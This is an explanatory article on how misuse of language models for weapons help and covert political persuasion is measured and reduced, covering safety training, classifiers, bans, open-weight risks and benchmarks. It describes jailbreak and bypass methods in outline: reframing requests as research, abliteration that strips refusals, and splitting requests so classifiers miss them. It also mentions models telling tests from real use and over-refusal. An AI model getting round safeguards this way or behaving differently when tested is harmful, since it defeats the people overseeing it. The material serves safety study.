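# Misuse of released language models for harmful instructions and political persuasion, and how it is measured

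## What counts as misuse and what can be measured

A language model is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes replies to whatever a person types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their models in chat apps and rent them to other firms, which build products with them. A *deployed model* is a language model that the public or paying customers can use, together with the filters and rules around it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week.

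Some people ask language models for help with building a bomb or planning an attack. Others use them to write political propaganda under false names. Developers try to prevent both with safety training (which teaches a model to decline harmful requests), filters on requests and replies, and account bans, but some misuse still gets through. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), no current generative AI system is immune. It is harder to say how much misuse gets through, partly because people who quote a figure for it are often counting different things.

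### Two kinds of misuse

*Misuse* is a person's use of a model to cause harm or to do something the provider's usage policy forbids. The *usage policy* is the provider's published set of rules on what its models may do for people. These two criteria only partly overlap. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit terrorism and weapons development, but also academic dishonesty and real-money gambling, so a raw count of policy violations could consist largely of students cheating on essays. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) defined misuse in terms of harm, as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They conceded that "harmful" is a value-laden word and kept to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful. Intention is also hard to judge from text alone, because a novelist and an attacker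 can type the same question about explosives.

The big providers have nearly the same rules on physical harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in its version of November 2026, bars users from designing or producing weapons and explosives and from facilitating any act of violence. OpenAI bars weapons development, procurement and use. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that facilitates violent extremism, terrorism or violence generally. Anthropic may write different restrictions into contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, but these exceptions don't cover an ordinary user who asks for working bomb instructions. The prohibited content also appears in the reply itself, so a *grader* (the person or model that decides whether a test reply was harmful) can in principle identify it by reading the reply, given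 enough expertise to tell working instructions from nonsense.

Political persuasion is different because arguing for a candidate or against a tax is lawful in most places and is a large part of democratic life. It becomes misuse when it deceives people about who is speaking, uses false identities, fabricates quotations or events, or tries to trick people out of voting. The text may show no sign of this. The same paragraph praising a candidate could be a volunteer's leaflet or the first of a thousand posts by invented citizens, and the difference lies in which account posts it and who is behind that account. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used the company's model, Claude, to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. An *influence operation* is a coordinated effort of this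 kind that aims to sway opinion and hides who is behind it.

The definition of political misuse also changes over time and differs between companies. Anthropic used to prohibit all campaign and lobbying content. According to its *Usage policy update*, it narrowed the ban in 2025 to deceptive or disruptive uses after users complained that the old rule hindered policy research and civic education. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* are broader and prohibit campaign messaging at scale even when it is honest. A batch of truthful, openly labelled campaign emails could therefore count as misuse at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, so the two companies' violation rates are not directly comparable.

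A single set of correct weapons instructions could contribute to many deaths in the wrong hands. Covert political campaigns cause damage by reaching many people or by reaching people in a close contest, since one persuasive message does very little. A count of successful requests is therefore a more meaningful measure for weapons than for propaganda.

### From attempt to harm

Several steps separate a typed request from an injured person or a misled electorate. Someone attempts misuse, the model replies, the reply contains usable content (correct and complete enough to act on), and the person acts on it, which may or may not cause harm.

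Anderljung and Hazell drew a similar sequence, called the Misuse Chain, to show that a society can intervene on the capabilities a person needs, the route by which misuse does damage, and the response afterwards. They stressed that the person nearly always needs things that no model supplies, such as the ingredients for a toxin or authentic-looking social media accounts for spreading propaganda. Later case work is consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the people the company catches typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that one Chinese influence operator used more than one company's model. A person refused by one model may therefore just switch to another, and a harmful reply may not lead to any harm.

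Researchers have a separate quantity for most of these links:

| Link in the chain | Quantity | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | Prevalence | The share of real conversations or accounts that involve misuse |
| Reply to a plain request | Compliance rate | The share of test requests that the model carries out |
| Reply under determined attack | Attack success rate | The share of harmful test requests that yield a reply judged harmful |
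| Usable content and action | Uplift | How much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means |
| Change of belief | Persuasive effect | The difference in opinion between people exposed to a message and a comparison group |

In a "determined attack", testers word or steer a request so that the safeguards fail to stop it. These techniques are called *safeguard bypasses*, or more commonly jailbreaks.

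A model that declined every request would score zero, the best possible score, on both reply measures, but it would be useless. Anderljung and Hazell discuss this problem as the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. In their example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 declined a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. Declining a harmless request is called *over-refusal*, and a low compliance rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

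None of the five quantities is a measure of harm, and getting from one to the next takes argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concedes that adversarial testing can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, while relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. The most explicit attempt to close the gap comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, who worked through the reasoning for a hypothetical developer. Testers try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many they obtain for each hour they spend getting round the safeguards. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then needs two curves. One gives the probability *p(t)* that a novice succeeds at the harmful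 project after spending time *t* on it. The other gives the share *w(t)* of would-be attackers who are prepared to spend that long. For *N* attempts a year, the expected number of successes comes to roughly

*N × Σ w(t) · p(t)*,

where the sum runs over all lengths of time. Safeguards work by pushing *p(t)* down, because every useful answer now costs more hours. The developer makes the calculation once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant, attaches a harm to each success, and subtracts.

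This method is valuable because it shows which numbers are missing. Test results supply part of *p(t)*, but much of the rest, including how long attackers will persist, comes from surveys of experts. The method covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, which excludes any government propaganda office. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, which makes this assumption less reliable.

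### The residual misuse rate and its denominator

The *residual misuse rate* is the misuse that still succeeds with all safeguards on, as a share of a stated total, such as all test prompts, attempts or conversations. The rate cannot be interpreted without knowing which total was used.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people send a deployed model a billion messages and one in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse. Of those 10,000 attempts, the safeguards stop 98% and the other 200 succeed. A company could truthfully report the residual misuse rate as 2% of attempts or as 0.2 per million messages. If harmless traffic doubled the next month while the attackers carried on as before, the second figure would halve to 0.1 per million, even though 200 attempts would still succeed.

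A third possible denominator is the number of people who tried. If 500 people (another invented number) made those 10,000 attempts, 20 each, and every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability that a given person succeeded at least once would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Safeguards that stop 98% of attempts would then have failed against about a third of the people making them. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a bypass can use it again, so the 200 successes might belong to a dozen skilled users while everyone else gave up. The rate per attempt is 2% in both cases, but for weapons the number of people who succeeded probably matters most.

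"Attempt" needs a definition too. Clymer and colleagues count misuse as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. By that standard, the 10,000 example messages might amount to a few dozen attempts, or none. In a laboratory test, the denominator is the list of prompts that the designers wrote. A 2% success rate on such a list gives some information about the safeguards but none about how often people attempt misuse.

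Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, in which about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Over the whole sample, that would be about five conversations, few enough that chance alone could have made it two or ten. The figure is a prevalence, so it covers requests whether or not Claude complied, and it can include only the violations that the analysis recognised. Conversations specifically about elections or voting made up 0.51% of the total. If both percentages share a base and all the violations fell within election conversations, about 0.4% of those conversations, or one in 250, contained a violation.

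Prevalence also depends on when it is measured. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, more than 5% of US conversations in its Claude app concerned elections or voting, about ten times the October share. If one in 250 of those conversations had still broken the rules, the prevalence of election misuse across all conversations would have risen about tenfold without election users behaving any worse.

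### History: from GPT-2 to the first system cards

Companies began watching for misuse of language models before they had products built on them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions, fearing people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers set during training), that month, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI staged the release to give itself time to look for misuse after each step.

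Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), reporting OpenAI's findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted potential misusers into three tiers: low-skilled people with few resources, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored teams. They also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate, where they saw people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but found no direct misuse. They attributed most of the discussion to press coverage of the model's announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. Among the outside partners, Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might exploit the model. Researchers have continued to study both questions.

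The overall finding was "minimal evidence of misuse", which is weaker than it sounds, as Solaiman and colleagues largely acknowledged. Public forums reveal the two lower tiers, but the third tier, which they thought the most likely to have both the means and the motive, does not plan in public. They also knew that several governments had already experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. OpenAI could not observe actual use either, because GPT-2 was what people now call an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so no provider handles the user's requests. Staged release was also vulnerable to leaks. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the model's weights leaked 12 days later. Anderljung and Hazell add that in early versions,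 a user could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

Providers that hosted their models could measure how people used them. At first OpenAI vetted the applications that developers wanted to build on its models. The changelog OpenAI keeps with its policies shows that developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022. In November 2022 the company dropped registration and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations, so most of the checking now happened after launch, on real traffic.

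At about the same time, developers made more of their pre-launch testing public through system cards, which are documents published with a model that report its known risks, the tests for them and the safeguards in place. OpenAI published one for DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and one for GPT-4 in March 2023, the latter among the first for a language model. The GPT-4 card printed an early version's replies to harmful requests next to the launch version's, so readers could see some of what the safeguards had changed.

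### Where the evidence comes from

The easiest way to gather evidence is to send a fixed list of harmful requests to several models and count how many each one carries out. This shows how the models respond when people ask plainly. Expert testers who try to defeat the safeguards come closer to a determined attacker, and the hours they need can be more informative than their success rate. To study the later steps, where people use a model's answers or are influenced by them, researchers have to recruit participants. Controlled trials give some participants an AI model and others only the usual tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do at a task that stands in for a dangerous one. Persuasion experiments compare the opinions of people who have talked with a model or read its arguments with those of people who have not.

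Real-world evidence comes mainly from providers' samples of their own traffic and from reports of individual cases. Providers can use the samples to estimate how common misuse is, but outsiders can rarely check the estimates, which leave out downloaded models entirely. Only case reports follow people from first request to final act, but they cover a handful of people and don't give a rate of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse"; the company chose the most notable and novel ones it had found.

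## How safety training, filters and account bans reduce misuse

Developers of hosted models combine several safeguards because none of them stops every harmful request. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring limit the damage when one of them fails.

Most evidence that a safeguard works comes from comparing a model with and without it. Researchers send the same requests to both versions and count the harmful replies. This is fairly easy for training and filters but much harder for bans, because nobody can rerun a month of real traffic with the banned users still in it.

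### Safety training

A model that has only been through its main training phase predicts text, and it may continue a request for bomb instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. *Safety training* makes some replies more likely than others. In one long-established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read pairs of replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B comes to

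*1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))*.

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either reply, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The developer then has the language model write many replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters preferred a polite refusal over a reply with bomb instructions, similar refusals become more common, including for requests that no rater saw.

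Human ratings are slow to collect and leave the rules behind them unstated. Anthropic's researchers tried to fix both problems in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own replies using a principle, then trains on the rewritten versions. Next, an AI model picks whichever of two replies better fits the principles, and these choices train the reward model. The developer can change a rule by editing the list, without collecting new human labels. The researchers also wanted the model to explain its objections instead of giving the evasive replies that their earlier training had produced.

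A constitution, the list of principles used to train a model, can be very short. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) examined whether a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could produce a fairly harmless model. It also warned that a very short constitution leaves important value judgements to an opaque AI model. A developer that wants predictable answers on topics such as explosives probably needs more specific rules.

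With these methods, a model can learn which replies score well without working out which rule applies. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can be trained to work through the relevant policy in those steps. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models this way, using a method called *deliberative alignment*. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. Each training prompt has a label for its safety category. The developer gives a capable reasoning model (the teacher) the prompt and the policy for that category, and records its reasoning and answer. The model in training then gets the prompt without the policy and learns to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to recall the policy. In that study, larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training prompts.

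Researchers outside OpenAI initially had no published set of policies to try this with. *STAR-1* (2025) supplied one, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write a policy for each of eight safety categories. Each policy states an objective and gives rules for responding. The *STAR-1* training set has only about a thousand examples.

### From refusal to safe completion

If a developer trains a model mainly to decide whether to refuse, its response depends heavily on how the user phrases the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They used two phrasings to ask o3 for the same electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

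Their alternative, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, judges the reply and largely ignores the apparent motive. The first training stage works like deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully. Where a topic is restricted but not banned, it gives general information and leaves out the operational detail, and this is the *safe completion*. Where even that would break the policy, it declines, explains briefly why, and suggests something else. In the second stage, one reward model scores each reply for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

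*r = h × s*.

In a hypothetical example, a complete set of dangerous instructions might be very helpful (*h* = 1) but entirely unsafe (*s* = 0), so its reward is 0. A curt refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2 gets 0.2. A reply that only explains the general principles and points to the safety regulations might get 0.7. Under this rule, a model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the policy allows, and a small lapse reduces the reward less than a serious one.

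OpenAI rewrote its policy on criminal wrongdoing so that the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user seems to be seeking instructions. The model now answers a question about how car thieves operate with a broad overview of well-known methods. It still refuses a user who announces a plan to blow up a building, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

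Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four replies to each. In a pair of models that differed only in safety training, the one trained with safe completion gave safer replies to ambiguous requests and about equally safe replies to openly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, though those two models differ in many other respects. OpenAI ran these evaluations itself and largely used its own models to grade the replies.

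An outside test found a similar weakness in many other models. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. According to its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), the models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose. When the testers presented the same requests as research, compliance rose to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's article on the pilot, suggests that developers built refusals around the questions they expected.

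### Less-used languages

Models also refuse harmful requests less often in languages that make up little of their training text. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open-weight models on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of the harmful requests in ten widely used languages, including English, Russian and Chinese, but 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They still answered most harmless requests in those six languages, so the drop was not part of a general failure to respond in them.

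One possible explanation is that the models cannot detect that a Khmer request is harmful. Aziz and colleagues tested this using the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes from the text of a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in the widely used languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a direction *v* that represents harmfulness. A new request with activations *h* has a harmfulness score of *h · v*, which is large when *h* points the same way as *v*.

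This score still separated harmful from harmless requests in the six less-used languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But the scores were lower overall, and harmful requests often fell below the range in which the models normally refuse. When the researchers artificially raised the score, many refusals returned.

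That makes the problem look easier to fix than a gap in understanding would be. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to set a threshold for that language, then strengthened the harmfulness signal only for requests above it. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests widened from about 34 percentage points in the untreated models to 54.5. Some harmful requests still got through. The three models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the gap may differ in current leading models.

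### Classifiers before and after the model

A *classifier* is a separate model that labels a request or a reply as allowed or not allowed. It can stop misuse that safety training fails to prevent, and the provider can update it without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to prevent misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

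One way to build a filter starts with a written constitution that lists forbidden kinds of content, such as help with obtaining restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as school chemistry. A model without safety training writes large numbers of requests and replies in both categories. The developers vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known bypass techniques, and they mix in ordinary harmless text. They then train language models to tell forbidden content from permitted content.

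One classifier checks the request before the main model answers. Another checks the reply as the model writes it and estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply mid-sentence. During testing, a fault in the system let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one tester's apparent success depended on that fault.

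Sharma and colleagues tested how well classifiers block automated attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and get answers to ten chemical-weapons questions. Some attempts used techniques that were not in the classifiers' training data. The classifiers cut the success rate against a safety-trained Claude model from 86% to under 5%. The researchers had first discarded any attempt that failed against a model with no safety training, so the 86% is the success rate among attempts already known to work on an unprotected model.

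A second comparison used a sample of attempts by human testers and added the safeguards one at a time:

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model scored low here, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful. The table covers only people trying to get round safeguards. Safety training appears to have made almost no difference to their results, but the table doesn't measure how often training stops someone who just asks.

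The system that reached 0.5% would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude app, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues cut the refusal rate to 1.74% for the same range of weapons by using a longer list of permitted topics, better training data and new thresholds. The attack success rate on the same sample also fell. The version limited to chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model because the classifiers are themselves language models and must process all the text.

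The successor system was designed to use less compute and to fix a weakness found in further testing. The original classifiers judged requests and replies separately, and attackers found ways to make each look innocent on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used one classifier to read the reply together with the request. This *exchange classifier* was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

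To save money, they put a cheaper check in front of it. Their final system uses a *linear probe*, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the main model's activations and turns it into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It watches every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a full classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

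*z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier*.

Combining the probe with the classifier works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes. Two ordinary classifiers miss more of the same cases, so adding a second one helps less.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses per million test queries |
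|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The paper's main figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the compute-heavy exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the original design. If that design still added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final system would add less than 1%.

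The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compared their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported, but when they reran the original design, it refused only 0.073%. The last column also rests on very few events. Testers found 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries against the original design and one in 198,000 against the final system. At the original rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries, and chance alone would have given them one or none about 12% of the time. The cost saving is therefore much better established than the gain in robustness over the original design.

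Both papers trained and tested their classifiers on weapons capable of mass casualties, so the results can't be assumed to hold for someone planning a knife attack. They are even weaker evidence about covert propaganda, which a single conversation may not reveal.

### The cost of over-refusal

A refusal rate as low as 0.05% still produces many refusals on a large service. In the earlier invented example of a billion messages, 10,000 of which are serious attempts at misuse, a system with that rate would refuse 500,000 messages. Even if it caught all 10,000 attempts, 98% of its refusals would affect people doing nothing wrong. At 0.38% it would refuse 3.8 million messages, and at the prototype's 44%, 440 million.

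After a mistaken refusal, the user usually only has to spend a minute rephrasing the request. For the most dangerous subjects, 50 or even several hundred mistaken refusals for each attempt at misuse stopped may be acceptable. The same ratio would be hard to defend for political writing, where a single successful request does far less harm.

Filters may also refuse harmless requests from chemists and other scientists more often than those from most users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more refusals for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than an ordinary classifier did.

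Soldiers have a similar complaint. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), from the company EdgeRunner AI, points out that military staff need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. The company tested 31 public models on legitimate military questions and found refusal rates as high as 98.2%. It works on military models, so it has an interest in the result, but its attempt to remove the refusals from one of them shows how excessive refusal gives respectable users a reason to want models that never refuse.

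Vetted access can relieve this pressure without loosening the rules for everyone. The provider checks who a customer is and what they do, then relaxes particular restrictions for that account, so a vaccine laboratory can get detailed answers that an anonymous user cannot. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions for approved partners work this way. The arrangement depends on good checks, though, and someone with a stolen login or a dishonest employee would also have the wider permissions. It also favours large institutions over independent researchers and students, who may have equally good reasons to ask but fewer documents to prove it.

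### Monitoring, identity checks and bans

Classifiers have to decide within moments, usually from one conversation. Monitoring happens afterwards, so a provider can compare an account's conversations over several weeks or notice that 50 accounts are producing variations on the same political post. Monitoring probably matters more for influence operations than for weapons, because the deception lies in the pattern of accounts. It cannot take back a reply that a user has already read, so it suits harms that take many requests to carry out.

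When reviewers confirm misuse, the provider can ban the account, which stops further attempts but doesn't undo the replies already sent. In the earlier example, about a third of would-be attackers succeeded within 20 attempts at 2% each. If every blocked attempt also carried a 10% chance of a permanent ban, only about 16% would succeed. The share would return to a third if banned users could open a new account in a minute.

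Identity checks are meant to stop banned users from opening new accounts. A new email address is free, but a new payment card, phone number or identity document takes money and effort to get and may leave a trail for investigators. A well-funded propaganda office can get these more easily than a teenager can. Identity checks also require all other users to hand over personal data, and some lose the anonymity they need to ask about, for instance, an abusive partner or a repressive government.

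A user banned by one company can still use other companies' models. Every measure in this group works only when a provider controls the user's access to the model.

### Why these layers don't protect downloaded models

An open-weight model may be used without a provider controlling access. A company that hosts one can still add classifiers and ban customers. But *Guardrails Under Test* lists the controls that are lost when someone runs a downloaded copy privately: accounts, logging, content filters and the ability to withdraw access. The only safeguard that comes with the downloaded copy is its safety training. The original developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

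Users can remove that layer too by altering the model's parameters so that it stops refusing, a technique called *abliteration*. In Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot, two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests.

In a follow-up in October 2026, the organisation tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for safety in its original form and about 3 with its refusals removed. The altered version gave detailed answers to requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused, and every altered model in the study failed.

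Press accounts disagree about which models the study's headline failure rate of three in five covers. Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026) applies it to models whose safeguards had been removed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) and *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (The Express Tribune and Kitson, 2026) apply it to the whole set of more than 130. The figure almost certainly covers the whole set, because Tech Against Terrorism shared the research with CBS News directly, and the study found that all the models with their safeguards removed failed.

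The failure rate for unaltered models must then be below 60%, because the altered ones raise the average. For example, if 20 of 130 models had been altered (an invented number) and all 20 had failed, 58 of the other 110 would have failed, or 53%.

CBS News reports that a model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. If a test had 200 such questions and a model answered one in 200 on average, it would fail about 63% of the time. This strict rule makes sense for mass-casualty weapons, where one answer may be enough, but it gives the same "failed" result to a model that answers one question and a model that answers all of them.

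The fall from 97 to 3 is more convincing because it compares two versions of the same model on the same benchmark, but it does not measure how much the altered model would help an attacker. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and even when it complies, its answer may be wrong or no better than a web search. *Guardrails Under Test* also notes that removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, particularly in the largest models. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. This is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted service, because people who run a model privately leave little evidence.

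Modified models are easy to find. The Express Tribune reports that Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. There are probably fewer distinct models, since several repositories can hold versions of the same one. Tech Against Terrorism wants restrictions on distributing modified models and stronger protection against the removal of safeguards. Hugging Face replied that it moderates content that breaks its policies and that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies prohibit harmful uses.

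Restricting distribution would make altered models harder to find but would not affect copies people already have. A model that loses its dangerous abilities when someone removes its refusals would be a more lasting solution, but according to *Guardrails Under Test*, no open-weight developer has publicly and convincingly demonstrated one.

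## Tests with fixed sets of harmful requests

Most published comparisons of model safety start with a fixed list of harmful requests, because testers can give every model the same list. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the choice of requests, the grader, and whether the testers used the bare model or the finished product.

### How a prompt-set test is built

Testers usually start with categories of harm from usage policies, such as explosives, violent extremism or illegal drugs, and write requests for each. A varied set of requests is more useful than a long one, because fifty rewordings of one question about explosives add little to the original.

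Researchers also write harmless requests on the same subjects to measure over-refusal, and these are most useful when they closely resemble the harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) matches its prompts unusually closely. Its main test has 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins on a computer, and only the target protein changes within each set. The first prompt concerns an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. If a model answers the first and refuses the third, the protein is very probably the reason.

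Next, the testers collect replies. A language model normally picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Testers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most probable token, called *greedy decoding*, or they can keep it and collect several replies. Weidener and colleagues collected five replies to each prompt from each of 19 models.

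A grader then labels every reply. The grader is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Weidener and colleagues used a panel of models, none of which graded a model from its own company, and recorded the majority label. The graders chose between full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and a reply with no real content. Most published scores combine such labels into two categories and give the share of replies in one of them.

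### From HarmBench to current system cards

*HarmBench* is one of two projects from 2024 that shaped the current tests. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues built it because research groups were using different prompts, graders and settings, so their attack success rates could not be compared. They supplied a common list of harmful requests and a trained grader, and they fixed the length of the replies. *HarmBench* showed that changing only how much a model may write can move the attack success rate by up to 30 percentage points, according to *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026).

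In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues dealt with a different weakness. Many earlier tests counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the reply was useless. The *StrongREJECT* grader decides whether the model refused and then rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8*,

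where *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and so does a reply with the lowest rating on both scales. A fairly specific but unconvincing reply, rated 4 and 2, scores 0.5.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts, half of them secret, covering 12 categories of hazard. It gives each system one of five grades. A system earns the best grade if fewer than 0.1% of its replies break the benchmark's rules. The other grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from open-weight models.

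Developers also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card gives rates for two set-ups. In the first, software developers reach the model through the API, a direct connection for building products, with no added instructions. In the second, the model runs in the Claude app with a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation) that includes safety rules.

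| Model | Harmful requests: harmful reply, API | Harmful requests: harmful reply, app | Harmless requests: refused, API | Harmless requests: refused, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% | Not offered | 0.03% | Not offered |

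The system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies by a factor of about eleven and raised its over-refusal rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Neither set-up included the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in production, so real users should get fewer harmful replies than the table shows, and probably more refusals.

The 5.33% also includes many replies that discouraged drug use, because Anthropic deliberately grades strictly to catch a wide range of possible failures. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely, which is similar to the advice drug counsellors give.

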